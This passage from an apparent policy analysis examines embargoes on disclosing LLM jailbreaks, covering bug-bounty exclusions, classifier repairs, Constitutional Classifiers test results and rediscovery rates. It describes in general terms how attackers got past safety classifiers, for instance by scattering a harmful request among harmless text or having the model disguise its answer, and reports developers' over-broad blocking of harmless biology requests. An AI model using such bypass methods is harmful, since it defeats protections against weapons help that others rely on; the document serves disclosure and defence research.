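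### Jailbreaks as a different kind of problem

Google excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty, and *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person using it, so its effect on users is hard to assess. Jailbreaks are also hard to tell apart, which is a problem for a programme that pays only the first person to report a flaw. Finally, any model may have an infinite number of them, so fixing them all may be impossible. Google adds that jailbreaks still have real, negative effects.

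From the start, Google's bounty rules excluded harmful answers already available online and any issue the company already knew about (Google, 2023). When Google launched a dedicated AI bounty in 2025, it again excluded jailbreaks but encouraged people to report them by other means, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. By then it had paid more than $430,000 for other flaws in its AI products.

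In its point about sessions, Google overlooks the strangers a user might harm with the answer. Its point about duplicates concerns who gets paid, and a company can read a report without paying for it. The claim about infinite jailbreaks is a much more serious problem for supporters of embargoes. If the only real repair is better training of the whole model, which is one way to read Google's talk of long-term, cross-disciplinary work, then researchers who withhold one prompt for 90 days are not waiting for a real repair. The developer may block that prompt and leave the model about as easy to break as before.

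Most companies that mention jailbreaks agree with Google. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 11 policies named jailbreaks, and 8 of those excluded them, but every policy that specifically mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. In explaining why they excluded various kinds of AI flaws, Meta cited results that "cannot consistently be reproduced", and OpenAI said that problems with a model's security are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

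Piao and colleagues compare a jailbroken model to a spell-checker. Nobody expects a spell-checker's maker to stop it correcting the spelling in an abusive letter, because the program is doing its job and the writer is responsible for the abuse. A jailbroken model likewise hasn't let an intruder into anyone's account. On this view, the test is whether somebody has broken a security rule, for example by reading another customer's data, and existing policies already cover AI flaws that allow this. The comparison is weaker when a developer uses safeguards against weapons to justify releasing a powerful model, because bypassing them defeats a protection that other people rely on.

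Excluding jailbreaks from a bounty would matter less if another reporting channel worked. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, SpaceXAI's terms state that "model issues are out of scope" and direct people to the safety address that Barton-Cooper used. Meta excludes jailbreaks too, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found concrete ways to report them only at OpenAI and Anthropic. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least provide dedicated reporting channels and monitor trends, even if they keep harmful content out of their bounties.

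### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI's position is more mixed. Its public Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 25 March, leaves jailbreaks to private campaigns on particular harms. The public program covers hijacked AI agents, agents that take harmful actions on their own, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions.

OpenAI's public programme accepts a report that someone can hijack an agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This weakens one of the usual arguments for exclusion, because it shows that OpenAI can judge an unreliable AI flaw by setting a minimum success rate. Meta could address its worry about reproducibility in the same way. A lower threshold might make sense for jailbreaks, because an attacker can try again.

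OpenAI will also consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A jailbreak that a new classifier can block seems to have such a step. It is less clear that the jailbreak harms users, since the user is usually the one causing the harm. Still, requiring such steps is sensible for an embargo, because it separates flaws a developer can act on from general complaints about a model.

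OpenAI offers large rewards for universal jailbreaks in its private biology programme, so it evidently finds individual reports useful, even if it may be paying partly to learn how strong its safeguards are rather than to fix each weakness. The case for excluding jailbreaks from public programmes then has to rest on volume, cost or danger. Each of these can justify limiting who may submit reports without justifying the lack of response that finders get elsewhere.

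### CERT/CC's view of AI flaws

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) describes a thought experiment by CERT/CC staff in which flaws in machine-learning systems receive CVE identifiers, the catalogue numbers for known software flaws. Academic researchers knew these machine-learning flaws well but had no clear way to communicate with the people who ran the affected systems. Spring's summary of the work concludes that identifiers could open communication between the two groups and introduce researchers to the practical side of security.

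An identifier is useful even if nobody has a complete fix, because operators still need to know whether a problem affects them. This is a reason to coordinate reports of AI flaws whether or not Google is right about repair. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, an announcement about FLARE-AI, similarly says that a flaw in one model may also exist in dozens of products built on it. For jailbreaks, an identifier would probably have to cover a class of technique. Numbering every prompt would fill the catalogue with small variations, which is the difficulty Google describes.

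### Evidence that would support each position

Posting a jailbreak immediately reduces total misuse only if it shortens what Schneier calls the window of exposure by a larger factor than it raises daily misuse. Suppose a developer would take 30 days to block a jailbreak after a private report, but only 2 days if the prompt were public. Posting then reduces total misuse only if daily misuse while the prompt still works rises less than 15-fold. If the developer would have blocked it in 3 days after a private report, daily misuse must rise less than 1.5-fold.

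These figures are invented, but they show that the case for immediate posting holds only if attackers would find the jailbreak quickly compared with the time a private repair takes, or if the developer won't act without publicity. A fixed deadline also deals with an unwilling developer, though it means a longer wait. The calculation treats all misuse as equally harmful, which understates the harm of posting in biology, where one person who copies one answer on the first day could do most of the damage.

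Developers hold some of the best evidence on rediscovery, where different people find the same jailbreak independently. Anthropic could search its Fable 5 monitoring records for earlier uses of each newly reported method. If unrelated accounts had often used a method before it was reported, keeping it secret was giving little protection. Several reports of the same method within a few days would also suggest this, unless the finders had copied it from the same forum. If the records usually showed no earlier use, publishing the prompt would give attackers something new.

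Google's position depends on individual reports being of little use in repair. A developer could test this by training a classifier on a few examples of a reported jailbreak, then trying reworded versions and other attacks of the same class. If those still worked about as often as before, Google would be largely right. If they mostly failed, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would be right that a few examples can block a class, even if other classes still worked. A harder test would give skilled outsiders the same model after each round of fixes and record how long they took to break it again. If that time had not risen after fifty fixes, an embargo on the next jailbreak would achieve very little.

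## Whether a jailbreak can be fixed, and how fast

Google disagrees with Barton-Cooper and Gleave about whether developers can fix jailbreaks, partly because "fix" can mean several things. A developer can block the known prompt, retrain a safety classifier, ban accounts that misuse the model, or retrain the model itself. These fixes take anywhere from a day to months, so an embargo long enough for one may be far too short for another.

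### Four kinds of repair

The quickest repair is a filter that blocks the wording of the reported prompt. It needs no training, so a developer can add it soon after the report arrives. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) automated this work by having a language model write text patterns that matched a jailbreak, then revise any pattern that also matched harmless prompts. Users can often get past such a filter by rewording the prompt, so it is mainly a stopgap. For the most severe cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic proposes to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

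Retraining a classifier takes longer but protects against more attacks. The developer has a language model generate many variants of the reported prompt, then trains the classifier on them alongside harmless requests. Anthropic took about two weeks to do this for Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes many shorter rounds between May and August 2025, in which the UK's AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tried again. The two organizations met about once a week, and the work produced more than a dozen detailed reports.

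Only some of those reports led OpenAI to retrain a classifier. Others concerned mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its products, which let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case at Anthropic, in which an apparent universal jailbreak turned out to come from a software error that sent users up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) after a classifier had flagged the answer. A developer can fix mistakes like these completely, as it would any other bug.

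Ordinary security flaws can also take much less time to fix. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, found two in ChatGPT agent. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could have taken over the computer systems it was using. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. They were not misuse jailbreaks, so that speed is a poor guide to how long a classifier fix takes.

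Banning an account takes effect at once, but the developer first has to notice the misuse and gather enough evidence to act. A ban also leaves the weakness in place for anyone else who has the prompt. As a milder measure, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, while letting them keep their accounts.

Retraining the model is usually the slowest repair. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques, and it reports the gain for a new model rather than for an update to the old one. Of the four repairs, retraining is the closest to the long-term effort that Google describes. An embargo that waited for retraining could last until the next major release.

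### Blocking a class of jailbreaks from one example

Peng and colleagues tested whether a developer that has seen a few examples of a jailbreak can block the whole class. They used six published attack strategies, including gradually steering a conversation and putting the request in code, against GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, checked each prompt before it reached the model.

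For each strategy, the researchers gave the defence 1 to 25 successful attacks. Another language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers tested the repaired system on new attacks that used the same strategy and on altered versions of it that the defence had never seen, such as one that used a different code.

Of five defences, retraining Llama Guard on the examples and imitations worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the success of attacks by an average of 99.6% on the reported strategies and 93.6% on the unseen variants. At those rates, an attack that originally worked half the time would then work about once in 500 attempts in its reported form and about once in 31 as a new variant. Text patterns also did well on the reported strategies, but much worse on the variants.

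Most of the protection depended on the imitations. The retrained classifier let through about 12% of attacks across both tests without them, and about 1.3% with the full number. It refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before retraining. One report can therefore be enough to start a useful repair, provided it contains the working prompt.

These results support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a few examples can be enough to block a class of jailbreaks. The results are weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the researchers chose the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker sees which attempts fail and changes the next one. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know a developer's repair method may design jailbreaks to exploit it. Their experiment also assumes that the developer has already noticed a successful attack, and they accept that rapid repair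 may not be enough where a single harmful answer could cause substantial damage.

### Results from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has since published tests of classifiers closer to those it uses in its products. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because their training data is generated from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Language models turn the list into example requests and answers, then translate, paraphrase and disguise the examples for variety. When a new danger appears, staff can edit the list and generate new data from it.

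Sharma and colleagues first had people try to break a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 participants to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one that got the model to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. About 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

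The researchers then built a more practical version to block help with chemical weapons. In automated tests it stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The participants had attacked only the prototype, so their 3,000 hours of work provide little evidence of how well the practical version would resist human attackers.

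*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found weaknesses in the 2025 design, which used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Attackers got past the first by scattering a harmful request among harmless text, and past the second by having the model disguise its answer. Some disguised answers make no sense without the request, so more training could not have taught a classifier to recognise them from the answer alone.

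Anthropic therefore had to change the design. The new classifier reads each answer together with the request, which made the safeguards about 50% more expensive to run. Anthropic then cut the cost by splitting screening into two stages. The two papers came out a year apart, so a weakness in the design can plausibly take months to fix, even if a developer can cover a gap in the training data within weeks.

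Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a weakness as serious if one attack got the system to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. For this comparison they rebuilt the 2025 design with different settings, so its refusal rate differs from the figure above.

| System | Added computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
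|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Version for production | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is large and clear. The gain in robustness is harder to measure, because testers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 queries to the system in the last row. At the two-stage version's rate, they would have found about two in that many queries, so the difference between the last two systems could be due to chance. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have found about four. Skilled testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

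Even when a classifier doesn't block a jailbreak, it can make the jailbreak less useful by forcing attackers to use more awkward methods. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions with and without two such methods. The model answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, 49% under one method and 32.3% under the other. The difference between the two methods suggests that attackers may find others that reduce accuracy less.

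### More refusals of harmless requests

Developers can stop a technique quickly by blocking everything that resembles it, but this also blocks many harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 this way, with almost all biology questions blocked. It then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, consulting experts and retraining. Anthropic says the August 2026 update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less than people asking about their lab results.

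Low refusal rates can still affect many people. The 0.38 percentage point increase that Sharma and colleagues measured would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations, and the increase was larger for chemistry questions. When a developer rushes to fix a chemical-weapons jailbreak, students and chemists are therefore likely to face a larger increase in refusals than the average user. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026), in a discussion of Fable 5's limits on AI development work, that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers to respond to new threats.

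Over-blocking can also hinder outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a less capable model. Testers may learn little about the underlying model from a refusal.

A jailbreak may therefore have two repair dates, one for a broad block and a later one for the more precise classifier that replaces it. The finder could publish a general description after the first date. The new classifier could let the jailbreak work again, so the finder should also have a chance to retest it after the second.

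### Why a 99% block can still fail

If a repair blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt's outcome is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A repair that blocked 99.9% would reduce this to about 10%.

Real attempts are not independent. Suppose the classifier always blocks 99 out of a hundred wordings and never blocks the other one. An attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it has a 1% chance of ever succeeding. If they try all hundred, they are certain to find the one that works, and can then reuse it or give it to others. Attackers also learn from refusals, so their later attempts may be better than their first.

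Monitoring and bans limit how many attempts an attacker gets. If the developer in the independent example banned each account after ten blocked attempts, an attacker with one account would have only about a 10% chance of success and would need ten accounts to get back to 63%. By the end of its work with OpenAI in 2025, the AI Security Institute could find universal attacks only with sophisticated methods that set off many moderation flags. OpenAI had turned off bans for the testers, and says a malicious user making the same attempts would probably have been noticed and eventually banned. Bans protect less against someone who receives a finished prompt, since that person may need only one attempt.

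The odds can favour the developer when an attacker needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a scientific process. If the steps were independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a process would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak breaks the independence assumption, because one that works on the first step will probably work on the other nine.

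When a developer says it has fixed a jailbreak, it may mean that the original prompt no longer works, that the technique now rarely works, or that new variants rarely work either. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 it reproduces reported jailbreaks, applies a fix and tests again. Outsiders can't always check whether a fix worked. The AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in its tests. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version, according to The Decoder. The finder and the developer could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing to have someone else write new variants after the fix, so that the developer can't have trained on them.

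### When there is no complete fix

Companies that host an open-weight model can add a filter, as Peng and colleagues did for Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, but private copies may never change. The embargo could end once the developer has released a safer version or a filter and hosting companies have had a short, fixed time to install it. The prompt itself should stay secret for longer, since it will keep working on unchanged private copies.

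Other jailbreaks work on models whose developers have not heard about them. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, all six strategies had some success against Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, and five did against GPT-4o. This shows that a method can transfer between models, though not necessarily that a single prompt can. The same classifier guarded all three models, which may have made them more alike than commercial systems are.

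If a jailbreak is published once one company has fixed it, attackers may try it on other companies' models. This is a reason for the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. The embargo could end when every affected developer has confirmed a fix, or on a fixed date if some have not. If the finder discovers late in the embargo that another model is vulnerable, its developer could get a short extension, perhaps the two weeks or so that Anthropic needed to retrain a classifier.

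A weakness can also return in a later model. Developers have to rebuild some safeguards for each release. For example, the probe in Anthropic's production system reads one model's internal activations, so a new model needs a new probe. Newer models are not always safer. CyberScoop reported that the security company SplxAI found higher error rates in GPT-4.1 than in its predecessor across 11 categories of safety tests, though the tests did not focus on jailbreaks. To catch weaknesses that return, OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

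An embargo could end when the jailbreak fails on every model the developer currently offers, because the end date can't depend on models that don't exist yet. The developer would keep the prompt and test it on each new model before release. If the weakness came back, the finder could report it again and start a new embargo, preferably a shorter one, because the developer would already know the technique.

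The hardest jailbreaks to fix depend on an ability that the developer wants the model to have. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help security staff find flaws in their own software, but attackers can use the same ability to look for a way in. Blocking it completely would also stop defenders from using it. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows a higher rating for a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch.

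In such a case, the embargo could end once the developer changes who can use the ability, for instance by limiting the most dangerous uses to customers whose identity and work it has checked. The embargo could also end when the jailbreak no longer gives attackers anything new. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now get the lowest rating, because every scanner detects the flaw. A finder who had kept such a jailbreak secret could publish it once ordinary tools found the same flaws and the software's maintainers had released patches.

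## How soon others find the same weakness

An embargo protects the public only until somebody else finds the same weakness and uses it. If that usually takes years, keeping quiet for a month does little harm, but if it takes days, a long embargo mainly hides the problem from people who could have prepared for it. Researchers' estimates of the share of software flaws rediscovered within 90 days range from under 1% to about 20%. The evidence on jailbreaks is only indirect, so it matters why the software estimates differ so much.

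### Rescorla's case for saying nothing

Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that telling a vendor about a flaw might do more harm than staying silent, because a patch showed attackers where the flaw was and many users installed patches slowly.

Rescorla compared the two choices under an assumption that favours reporting, namely that only attackers ever rediscover flaws. Let p be the chance that an attacker does so. C_priv is the cost of attacks while only a few attackers know about the flaw, and C_pub is the cost of the attacks that follow a patch. Reporting the flaw leads to C_pub for certain. Silence leads to C_priv + C_pub with probability p, and otherwise to no cost at all. Reporting is therefore better only if

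p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the private attacks cost a quarter as much as the public ones, p has to be above 80%.

To estimate p, the chance that someone finds a given flaw, Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order. p is then the share of all flaws that people find during the software's life. He studied 1,391 flaws from ICAT, a US government index. If finding flaws used up the supply, people should have found fewer as the software aged. In four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, he saw no significant decline. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. If the supply is practically endless, two people will hardly ever find the same flaw.

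Rescorla also fitted a decay curve to the whole data set, though he expected this to overstate rediscovery. The curve had a time constant of 48.6 months, which implies a 6% chance that someone finds a given flaw within three months and a 22% chance within a year. His data were therefore compatible both with almost no rediscovery and with rediscovery of about one flaw in five each year.

Rescorla's argument against reporting is much weaker for hosted AI models, because users have no patch to install. After a complete fix, C_pub (the harm from attacks after public disclosure) is close to zero, so a private report is worthwhile even if rediscovery is unlikely. Rescorla noted that fixing flaws without disclosing them would change his calculation. His argument is stronger for open-weight models.

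### Duplicate reports to software vendors

Ozment answered Rescorla in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) by looking for actual cases of rediscovery. Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited finders for 182 flaws. Where Microsoft credited more than one person or company, Ozment used their public reports and emails with them to check whether they had worked separately. For 14 of the 182 flaws (7.7%), two or three finders had independently reported the flaw before the patch came out. He had dates for the later reports in only a few cases, where the gap between reports ranged from about six days to roughly two years.

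The true share of rediscovered flaws was probably higher than Ozment's 7.7%. Microsoft may not have credited every later report, and attackers who found a flaw had no reason to report it. Ozment could also count only rediscoveries made while Microsoft was working on a patch, which usually took less than three months. His figure is therefore not an annual rate, but it shows that rediscovery was too common to ignore.

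In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used the same approach on 2,679 flaws in four open-source projects. They included only high- and critical-severity flaws, except in OpenSSL, an encryption library, where they also included medium-severity ones. They counted a rediscovery only when two different parties had reported the flaw. Overall, 12.7% had at least one duplicate report.

| Software | Flaws studied | Flaws with a duplicate report | Share | Share within one month | Share within three months |
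|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.5% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% | 13.9% | 20.2% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% | – | – |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% | – | – |

These are corrected figures. The paper's first version also counted repeated reports from one person and duplicates that Google's automated testing system had generated by itself. Removing them lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. Counting duplicate jailbreaks would present the same difficulty, because one person with an automated tool can produce hundreds of similar prompts.

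The timing of rediscoveries is the most useful result for setting an embargo. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries within a year came in the first month. In Chrome, the first week had the largest share, and only 10 of the 195 duplicates came after more than six months. So a flaw that nobody else has found after three months is likely to stay secret for some time.

Some flaws may be easier to find than others. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other companies, gave Herr and colleagues figures that fit this explanation. Bug hunters rediscovered 16.9% of the flaws in its most severe category, but 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two. Something may also lead several people to look in the same place at once. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about three years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it independently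 within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so this case is missing from the count.

### RAND's collection of secret exploits

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, studied flaws that their owners had kept secret. They obtained data covering 2002 to 2016 on just over 200 exploits from a private group they call BUSBY. All the exploits used flaws with no public patch. They checked which of these flaws other people had since found and made public.

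Ablon and Bogart found a much lower rate of rediscovery than Herr and colleagues did. Outsiders had disclosed a median of 0.87% of the flaws in the collection over 90-day intervals and 5.76% over one-year intervals. The figure was 40% when Ablon and Bogart treated all 14 years as one interval. About a quarter of the exploits lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

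### Why the rates differ

Much of the difference probably comes from who was searching. Two people are more likely to find the same flaw if they search in the same way, and many of the people in the study by Herr and colleagues examined popular programs with similar automated tools. BUSBY's researchers wanted flaws they could turn into working exploits. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws than people who intend to publish do, and that manual analysis often finds different flaws than automated testing does.

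The studies also stopped counting at different points. Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until the vendor released a patch, since few people report a flaw that is already public. A project that patches within a week will therefore record few duplicates, even if its flaws are easy to find. RAND could track BUSBY's flaws for years because the vendors hadn't heard of them.

Neither study could count flaws that attackers found and kept secret. This matters most for RAND's figures, since governments use such estimates to decide whether to keep flaws for spying. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* explains that critics of that secrecy are concerned with how often rival agencies find the same flaws, while RAND measured how often flaws became public. (The VEP is the US government's process for deciding which flaws to disclose.) RAND also had far less data. Herr and colleagues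 estimate that only about 127 of the exploits had dates accurate enough to use, and they reject RAND's conclusion that less than 1% of flaws are rediscovered in 90 days.

Ablon and Bogart point out that a low rediscovery rate could mean either that flaws are very hard to find or that there are so many that people rarely find the same one. Secrecy is useful only in the first case. Suppose a model has 300 equally obvious jailbreaks and an attacker finds three of them. There is only a 1% chance that a researcher's secret jailbreak is among the three, but the attacker can break the model anyway. Blocking the researcher's jailbreak would also make little difference.

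All these studies use data from before language models could search for flaws. Duplicate reports have become much more common since then, so the older rates are probably too low for software today. Calculating a new rate would require knowing the total number of flaws as well as the number of duplicates.

### Evidence about jailbreaks

No published study appears to have directly measured how often different people find the same jailbreak. Most of the available evidence concerns how much effort it takes to find any working jailbreak.

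FAR.AI has estimated what that effort would cost for four models. Its researchers split known jailbreaks into building blocks and wrote a program to recombine them. They sent the models several hundred thousand prompts on subjects including chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker would need $58 to develop a universal attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area, or $24 for cyber alone. It estimated that finding a universal attack by this method would cost more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood the attacks.

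The number of jailbreaks also differed. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable ones for the two weakest models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some used components that anyone could find in about 15 minutes on public forums and in code repositories. These two models are therefore closer to the example with 300 equally obvious jailbreaks.

FAR.AI's figures assume an attacker who does little beyond running the tool. For some models, expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The estimates are also specific to FAR.AI's tool, and FAR.AI deliberately left some attacks out of the test. An attacker with a new kind of technique might therefore break Fable 5 for much less than $14,000, while one without a tool like FAR.AI's might have to spend more than $58 to break Grok.

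How soon someone finds a jailbreak depends on how much attackers spend searching, as well as on how much a jailbreak costs to find. If every dollar of searching has the same chance of success and FAR.AI's estimates are the average cost, attackers would need to spend a total of about $2.90 a day on Grok 4.5 to have an even chance of finding a universal jailbreak within 14 days. For a model that costs $14,000 to break, they would need to spend about $690 a day. One hobbyist could afford the Grok figure, but the larger sum would take a funded group or many hobbyists, so it is reasonable to expect a long delay for some well-protected models and almost none for weak ones.

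The AI Security Institute took six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5. If that is typical for a skilled team, a rival team could match a secret jailbreak within a working day of deciding to try. This case does not establish when a rival would start or whether it would choose the same method.

In at least one reported case, two people independently developed jailbreaks around a similar idea, but a single case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

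Ozment gives several reasons why different people find the same software flaw, which suggest that this may be common. People use similar tools, focus on the small part of a product worth searching, or hear about a new class of flaw and look for examples of it. Obvious flaws in a new product also tend to be found quickly. Jailbreakers similarly share prompts and try old tricks on each new model. Rediscovery is therefore likely to be quickest just after a model is released or a new technique is published.

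A developer could measure rediscovery by having two teams attack the same model without talking to each other. If one team found 40 jailbreaks, the other found 30, and six were the same, the second team would have rediscovered 15% of the first team's jailbreaks. If all jailbreaks were equally easy to find, the model would have about 40 × 30 / 6 = 200 in total. But both teams would tend to find the easy ones, so the total would probably be higher.

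The teams would have to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. For an embargo, a sensible test is whether one repair blocks both. Two differently worded prompts would then count as one weakness if the same retrained classifier stopped them. Anthropic pays only for new universal jailbreaks in its biology bounty, so it presumably makes this judgement already. It could publish the share of submissions that are duplicates without revealing any prompts.

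### How long the public is exposed

A simple model shows how rediscovery and repair time together affect the value of an embargo. Assume that nobody but the finder and the developer knows about a jailbreak on the day of the report, and that the chance of somebody else finding it stays constant from day to day. If λ is the daily rate, the chance of rediscovery within T days is

1 − e^(−λT)

If the chance of rediscovery is 15% a year, which is within the range Herr and colleagues found, the chance within 90 days is about 4%. If a jailbreak is easy to find and has an even chance of rediscovery within 14 days, the chance within 90 days is about 99%. The 14-day figure is only an assumption, but comparing the two cases shows how much the result depends on the rediscovery rate, λ.

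Next, suppose the developer needs F days to fix the jailbreak and nobody publishes it before then. The public is exposed from the day someone else finds it until the day of the fix. On any given day, the chance that someone else already knows is given by the formula above. Adding up those chances over all F days gives the expected exposed time:

F − (1 − e^(−λF))/λ

If the finder publishes the prompt on the first day, the public is exposed for all F days. These are the results for a fast and a slow repair:

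| Repair time | Published at once | Embargo, even chance of rediscovery in 14 days | Embargo, 15% chance of rediscovery a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3 days | 0.2 days | about 3 minutes |
| 30 days | 30 days | 14 days | about 5 hours |

If others can find the jailbreak easily, repairing it in 3 days instead of 30 prevents about 14 days of exposure. Publishing at once makes the result worse in every row. If others will soon find a jailbreak, that is therefore a good reason to repair it quickly, but it isn't enough to justify publishing the prompt immediately.

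Publication could still be better if it made the developer repair the weakness faster. In the slow, easily rediscovered case, it would have to cut the repair time from 30 days to less than about 14. With a 15% annual rediscovery rate, it would have to cut the repair time to under five hours. The calculation treats a day on which one attacker knows the prompt as equal to a day on which everybody does, so publication would have to speed up the repair by more than this.

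The model also helps in choosing a deadline. Suppose the embargo ends after D days, the developer still hasn't fixed the jailbreak, and the finder publishes the prompt. The embargo has then prevented an average of (1 − e^(−λD))/λ days of exposure compared with publishing on the first day.

| Length of embargo | Exposure prevented, even chance of rediscovery in 14 days | Exposure prevented, 15% chance of rediscovery a year |
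|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5.9 days | 7.0 days |
| 14 days | 10.1 days | 14.0 days |
| 30 days | 15.6 days | 29.8 days |
| 90 days | 20.0 days | 88.2 days |

If a jailbreak is easy to rediscover and someone else finds it after about 20 days on average, the first two weeks of an embargo prevent about 10 days of exposure. Extending the embargo from 30 days to 90 prevents only about four more days, and no embargo can prevent more than about 20 in total. Every extra week also leaves the developer under less pressure and keeps customers uninformed, so easy rediscovery favours a short embargo. If rediscovery is rare, a longer embargo keeps nearly all of its protective value.

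### The model's assumptions

The results depend on several simplifications, and some make an embargo look better than it is:

- **The rate is constant.** In the data from Herr and colleagues, most rediscovery came early. Drawing straight lines between their figures for Chrome gives about 6 days of exposure during a 90-day repair, and the same method gives about 12 for Android. A constant rate of 15% a year gives only 1.8.
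- **Nobody knew before the report.** If an attacker had already found the jailbreak, the embargo wouldn't prevent that attacker from using it on any day.
- **Searches are independent.** Ozment, in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, criticises this assumption in work on software. News that a model has been broken may send many people looking for the same weakness.
- **Nobody leaks the prompt.** Each extra company that receives a report adds some risk of a leak.
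- **The fix is complete.** If variants of the jailbreak still work, the public stays exposed after day F.
- **Whoever finds the jailbreak misuses it at once.** This makes an embargo look worse than it is, since many finders are researchers who would report the jailbreak or do nothing with it.

Some jailbreaks are also rediscovered much faster or slower than the average rate suggests. Suppose one in five has a 50% chance of being rediscovered within 14 days, while the rest have a 15% chance within a year. If a repair takes 30 days, the public is exposed for about three days on average across all jailbreaks, but for 14 days when the jailbreak is easy to rediscover and only five hours when it is hard. A single embargo length based on the average would suit neither kind.

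The finder and developer could instead start with a short embargo and extend it only if the jailbreak seems hard to rediscover. The finder's account of how much effort the discovery took and the developer's usage records would help them judge this. If no one else had found the jailbreak after 30 days, the chance that it was easy to rediscover would have fallen from 20% to about 5%. The developer could draw that conclusion only if its monitoring would have detected a rediscovery, since an attacker might use the jailbreak rarely and never report it.

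### Arora, Telang and Xu's model of deadlines

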